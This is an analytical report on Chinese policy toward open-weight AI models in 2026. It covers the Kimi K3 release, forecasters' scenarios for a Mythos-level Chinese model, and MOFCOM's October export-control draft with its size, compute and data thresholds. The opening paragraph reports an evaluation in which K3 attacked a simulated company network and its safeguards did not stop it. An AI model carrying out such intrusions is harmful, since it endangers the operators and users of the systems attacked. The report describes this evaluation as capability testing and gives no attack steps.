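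The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not stop it. The full attack takes 32 steps, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the testers concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone gave it a way in.

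K3 could therefore help some attackers, but it was still well short of the best American models. Beijing let the release go ahead, and the municipal government had even publicised the launch in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). If officials have a threshold for stopping a release, it is probably above K3's level. However, they may not have measured K3's hacking ability, because the CAC's formal tests did not cover it.

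### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year, and the American think tank IAPS forecast one for February 2027. ChinaTalk's staff imagined what would happen when such a model arrived, using a fictional Z.ai model called GLM 6.

Under open release, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours of launch, as it did with earlier models. Security researchers then discover what the model can do, and Beijing introduces stricter licensing for the model's successors. Under staged access, ministries and state companies such as State Grid use the model first to find holes in their own systems, and trusted private companies get access months later. Officials keep postponing a general release because nobody wants to be blamed for it. The public eventually gets the full model through an API and a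 weakened version as open weights. Under state lock-up, the government keeps the full model for its own use, including hacking foreign targets, and lets Z.ai release only a weakened version.

Schneider, Zakaria, Lily Ottinger and Zhang each gave probabilities:

| Forecaster | Open release | Staged access | State lock-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
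| Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

On average, they thought Beijing was about twice as likely as not to restrict such a model in some way. They work together and had argued about the question beforehand, so their forecasts are closer to one newsroom's view than to four independent views.

Zakaria raised his estimate of the chance of open release after K3 came out "without any fuss". He saw no sign that regulators checked models for hacking ability. Sheehan and Xu thought a surprise release very unlikely, because the CAC talks to the companies constantly and every lab gives it notice. But a regulator can know that a model is coming without knowing what it can do. Ottinger visited Chinese labs and got the impression that they would make their models exactly as safe as the law required. She still preferred staged access, because she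 thinks leaders want Chinese developers to have the best tools and doubt that the state could build better models than private labs.

Zhang, the outlier, pointed to China's history of secret strategic projects, including its early nuclear weapons programme, and argued that a model is easier to hide than a factory. She also said outsiders wouldn't find out if she was right, which makes her forecast almost impossible to score.

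A Brier score is one way to grade the others. It takes the forecaster's probability for each scenario, subtracts 1 if the scenario happened or 0 if it didn't, squares the result, and adds the three squares. A score of 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who gave each scenario one chance in three would always score 0.667. If staged access happens, Schneider scores 0.20² + 0.35² + 0.15² = 0.185. If open release happens, he scores 0.80² + 0.65² + 0.15² = 1.085. Zakaria gave the two outcomes equal odds, so he scores 0.55² + 0.45² + 0.10² = 0.515 either way.

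Schneider would therefore beat Zakaria by 0.33 under staged access and lose to him by 0.57 under open release. Leaving lock-up aside, Schneider's forecast has the better expected score only if staged access is more than about 63% likely. One result isn't enough to tell which of them is the better forecaster.

It may also be hard to say which scenario has happened. If a lab held a model back for two months while banks patched their systems, then published the full weights, Sheehan and Xu would have been right, but the outcome wouldn't match ChinaTalk's staged scenario, which ends with only a weakened open model. Moonshot waited eleven days between launching K3 and publishing its weights, and Ottinger wondered whether caution was part of the reason. A lab might also close its Mythos-level model just to make money. None of the three scenarios depends on an export licence, although MOFCOM was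 discussing limits on foreign access that summer and an export control proposal followed in October.

### The security state and the cost of hardware

Schneider's main reason for expecting restrictions had become more political since his 2025 comparison with guns. He now argued that open models bring the Chinese government "diffuse" benefits, such as good publicity and trouble for American AI companies, while the harms fall on a security apparatus that doesn't want to share hacking tools with everyone. Officials who stand to lose a lot usually fight harder than those who each gain a little. He also thought Xi would want to keep a powerful cyberweapon for China.

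However, openness also brings large, concentrated benefits to the labs, and regulators listen to them. In the days before the podcast, MiniMax's chief executive pledged 1% of the company's market value to open source, and a memo leaked online in which Z.ai's founder recommitted to it. Ottinger pointed out that everyone with enough expertise to brief the government about these models also has a stake in the industry.

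Xu objected that weights alone don't give a criminal much. He argued that the most capable models are so large that few people can run them, and that governments could police the limited number of companies with enough computing power. He spoke of attackers needing a cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, which is far more than one copy requires. K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes and an Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so about twenty chips could store the model, with a few more for working memory. Zakaria put the cost at a couple of million dollars. Xu's figure makes more sense for someone who wants to run thousands of attacks at once.

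This cost rules out bored teenagers, but not North Korea or a rich criminal gang, as Sheehan noted. An attacker could also rent access, since seven companies were already selling K3 through OpenRouter on the day its weights came out. Those companies can watch for abuse, which supports Xu's proposal, but nobody can watch a private copy. Xu argued more convincingly that the same model can find and fix the flaws it exploits. Sheehan thought Beijing might therefore delay the release until it had repaired its most important systems. Schneider doubted that a few months would be enough. He imagined a separatist group abroad using a GLM model to steal and publish party documents, and thought one such case would be "a dramatic shock to the system".

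### Webster's possible triggers

In August, Webster was not convinced that dissidents using open models would change Beijing's mind. Anyone in China using a model to mobilise people would still have to reach them through platforms that verify identities and monitor what users say. This is a good answer on dissent at home, but it doesn't address Schneider's point about hackers abroad.

He thought a cyberattack was a more plausible trigger, especially if the world blamed a Chinese model for a catastrophe, as many people blamed China for Covid. Even so, a higher test score might not alarm officials, because China's systems were already vulnerable and an attacker also needs skill, computing power and a motive. A new open model would matter if it let someone who already had all three do serious damage that they couldn't do before.

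The risk of biological or chemical weapons might also force a decision, perhaps after a laboratory demonstration. Webster noted that Beijing could respond by requiring developers to remove dangerous information from training data or to teach models to refuse requests for it. Refusals, like built-in censorship, offer weaker protection than data removal once a model is open.

The last possibility is an accident in the United States. People in Silicon Valley generally think the best open Chinese models are about six months behind the leading American ones, so Chinese officials may expect the Americans to run into new dangers first. After such an accident, Beijing could block the next Chinese release or allow it only after a specific fix. On this view, Beijing is calm about K3 partly because Chinese labs are behind, and that might change if they took the lead.

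Webster also questioned why analysts keep asking when the crackdown will come. He recalled a professor who compared American scholars' long wait for China to become a democracy to waiting for Godot, and suggested it might be more useful to study how Chinese politics works now. His warning is fair for people who are surprised by each new open release. It applies less to forecasts about a Mythos-level model, because K3 was not one and Beijing had not yet had to decide whether to keep such a model closed.

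## The October 2026 export control proposal as a test of the forecasts

While the Commerce Ministry and the labs were discussing limits on foreign access in July 2026, regulators had no standard way to block a model before release or to decide who could use it, according to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). CAC registration applies to chatbots for the Chinese public and doesn't cover model files on foreign websites.

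Beijing could still stop a release informally, as Webster points out, but an official would first have to know which model to worry about, and someone would have to take responsibility for stopping it. Informal intervention might work for one alarming model, but it's a poor way to sort through dozens of releases a year, and labs can't plan around it.

Trivium thought Beijing wanted something like the arrangement Washington had with American labs over Mythos. It warned that if a Chinese lab published a Mythos-level model, Americans without access to the best American models could use the Chinese one to attack China, or to attack third countries that might then blame Beijing. But cutting foreigners off from all new models could ruin the Chinese labs' position abroad.

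### The forecast of tiered control

The most specific forecast of a formal system came from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, on 13 August. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected Beijing to adopt something like the tiers that the law scholar Chen Bing had proposed at the court roundtable in May, with a security review for frontier models. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the same logic to a general audience. Cheung and Wang acknowledged that the idea was not yet in legislation.

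Some Chinese scholars wanted to go further. Huang Li proposed a list of models that labs could not publish at all, including any whose weights would help someone make chemical weapons or find security flaws in computer systems.

Cheung and Wang argued that open weights also serve Beijing's idea of security, because ministries, banks and the military can run a model offline on classified data and no foreign supplier can cut them off. This explains why the state wants Chinese weights, but not why it needs labs to publish them, since Z.ai could give its weights to the army privately. Their stronger argument is that Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to any model whose weights are public, which helps them compete with Nvidia.

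A more pessimistic forecast followed on 1 October, when the American Enterprise Institute published Fedasiuk's *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026). Fedasiuk thought China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

### What the ministries proposed

On 16 October, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of export-controlled technologies. Companies would be barred from exporting 14 of them and would need permission to export the other 26. The official notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), groups the 23 AI technologies under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 concern biomedicine and solar power.

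In a post on 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian said the draft would restrict models that used more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the global top ten for capability (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). The draft would also restrict models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", and ban the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category.

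Chinese models will probably cross the proposal's size threshold before its compute threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), and the largest Qwen 3.8 has 2.4 trillion. Both would have exceeded the size threshold if the rule had existed when their developers released them.

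The ranking threshold is harder to apply because a lab can count parameters before launch but can't be sure its model is in the top ten until other people have tested it. None of the three numbers measures hacking ability. CNAS had warned in July that officials without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities would misjudge some models, and that an open model wrongly allowed under a badly set threshold would spread worldwide.

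The draft covers hacking in separate entries. In answers to reporters published by CCTV News on 16 October, a MOFCOM spokesperson listed AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code among the prohibited technologies and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws among the restricted ones. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that the misuse of AI for malware was one of the ministry's reasons for the draft.

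The malware entry's effect depends largely on how officials read it. Almost any strong coding model can write some malicious code. If the entry covered all such models, it would effectively ban the release of nearly every Chinese flagship, and the ministry plainly did not present it that way. A narrower reading would cover only tools built to write malicious code. Officials could also take a middle position and decide that a general model as good at hacking as Mythos counts as malware technology. Schneider's forecast of a crackdown on "weapons-grade" models could then come true without any new law.

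### What counts as an export

The spokesperson's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. API use leaves the weights in China, so it isn't an export, while installing the model on a foreign customer's servers moves them abroad. The main cases for a model on the restricted list are as follows:

| What happens | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use the model through an API, app or website | Not an export |
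| A lab runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| A lab installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |
| A lab publishes the weights | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Someone abroad reuses weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The exemption also covers lightweight versions that run on a user's device. These don't fit the test very well, since the weights of a small model do leave China, but officials may not think small models are worth controlling.

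Under the proposal, a Beijing lab that wanted to publish a new model with 2.5 trillion parameters on Hugging Face would first check its training data, because a model trained on core data could not be exported. Even without core data, the model would be over the size limit and on the restricted list. The lab could open its API to the world immediately without an export licence. To upload the weights, it would apply for an automatic licence, which the spokesperson described as allowing export practically as soon as the company files. Once the weights were public, a bank in Singapore could download and run them without asking Beijing. The lab could also publish a version with 300 billion parameters without a licence if it trained that version on ordinary data and stayed below the other thresholds.

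If the lab skipped public release and installed the large model only at the Singapore bank, it would need an ordinary licence. The draft therefore regulates a free release to everyone, including China's rivals, less strictly than a private sale to one customer. An agency that mainly feared the spread of dangerous weights would probably not have written it this way. The draft makes more sense if the ministry mostly wants to oversee commercial deals, which is how Sheehan interpreted its involvement in July.

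A temporary rule took effect with the notice. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with MOFCOM before they export any of the listed technologies. The rule also covers exports already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The foreign control clause would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice.

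The temporary rule suits public release less well. The registration form has fields for the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, while a lab that posts weights online has no particular recipient and charges nothing. But an open licence gives people abroad permission to use the technology, so a cautious lab would register before uploading.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Its post of 22 October said they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to a request for comment from Reuters, and Stan had not independently verified the post. DeepSeek's models were already in use around the world, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes, so the announcement mattered for future releases and licences.

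The post suggests that officials count open release as something to register, which the notice had left unclear, and that they can process an application in six days or less. The notice tells companies to supply information and mentions no approval, but the post describes the two labs as having obtained rights. If officials already think of registration as permission, they may be slower to grant it when a model worries them.

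These were easy cases because both labs had published their main models for more than a year, and DeepSeek had a national AI fund among its investors. A state-affiliated account also had good reason to publicise quick approvals, since it was telling AI companies that they could carry on selling abroad "as usual". If a third lab had registered and received a call asking it to wait, nobody would necessarily have announced it.

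EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The release shows that the draft did not immediately stop open releases. Z.ai had attended the July talks, so it knew as well as anyone what the ministry was considering. But the release came so close to the proposal that Z.ai must have planned it beforehand, so it is much weaker evidence of what labs will do with models they design with the rules in mind. No comparable flagship release, open or closed, is identifiable from the weeks that followed.

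It is also unclear whether the draft has been adopted. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The comment period ended on 15 November, and no final catalogue could be found as of early December. That isn't surprising, since the ministries took almost a year to finish the revision they proposed in December 2022 and about six months to finish the one from January 2025. If they have not yet adopted this one, labs have to register but don't yet need a licence.

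### A closing door or a valve

In October, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote in "A Closing Door on Open Weights?" that the draft could mark a shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. By contrast, Catherine Thorbecke thought Beijing was still letting models leave the country while making clear that it could stop them, as she wrote on 23 October in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). As one would expect in a state-run newspaper, Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the new catalogue wouldn't impede technological exchange.

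Thorbecke's image of a valve describes the October text better. The ministry proposed to license open releases automatically and exempt everything already public, and it promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they fell behind. It also offered extra help to members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. Beijing would have had little reason to include these provisions if it wanted to end open releases.

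Chilukuri worries about what the ministry could do next. Before October, labs didn't have to deal with export officials to publish weights. If the catalogue takes effect as drafted, every flagship model above the thresholds will have to go through MOFCOM, and the ministry could delay releases simply by processing applications slowly. Outsiders might need months to tell a slow licence from a lab's own commercial delay. The two readings therefore differ less over the draft than over how Beijing will behave when it first sees a model it doesn't like.

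None of the five analysts has an identifiable public reaction to the draft, so only their earlier forecasts can be compared with it.

### Who expected a licensing system

Sheehan came closest to predicting the mechanism. In July he suspected MOFCOM of seeking a veto over deals and a role in model releases, and the draft would give it some of both. But the draft contains nothing like the hacking tests he expected from the CAC.

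Cheung and Wang came closest to predicting the draft's structure, expecting much the same division into free, licensed and prohibited tiers. The middle tier is looser than they forecast, because its licence is automatic and they expected a security review. The tiers also depend largely on data and intended use, whereas they expected officials to sort by capability. Their task was easier than that of the 2025 forecasters because they wrote after Reuters had reported the ministry's talks. Kendra Schaefer, whose expectation of stricter release rules also appears in Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), dated 25 July, had the same advantage. She was right that the rules would become stricter but did not say by what mechanism.

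Schneider forecast tighter controls in early 2025, long before any reporting on them, and his reason was close to the ministry's stated fear of attacks on critical infrastructure. But he expected the controls to stop dangerous models from spreading, and the draft hasn't been shown to stop any. Xu did not forecast a licensing system. His belief that openness would last fits the automatic licence fairly well, though it would fit better if there were no new rule. Fedasiuk's forecast is unresolved because it was about the most powerful models, and Beijing has not visibly refused one.

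No Chinese model is known to have matched Mythos by early December. Reuters reported in mid-October, in the story AsiaOne carried, that Chinese companies were still trying to develop their own versions and that Anthropic and OpenAI remained in the lead. ChinaTalk's three scenarios from July therefore remain unresolved. The dates Tang Jie and IAPS gave for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos have not yet passed. If Z.ai or another lab builds one and wants to publish the weights, it will have to register with MOFCOM or apply for a licence, depending on whether the catalogue is final by then.
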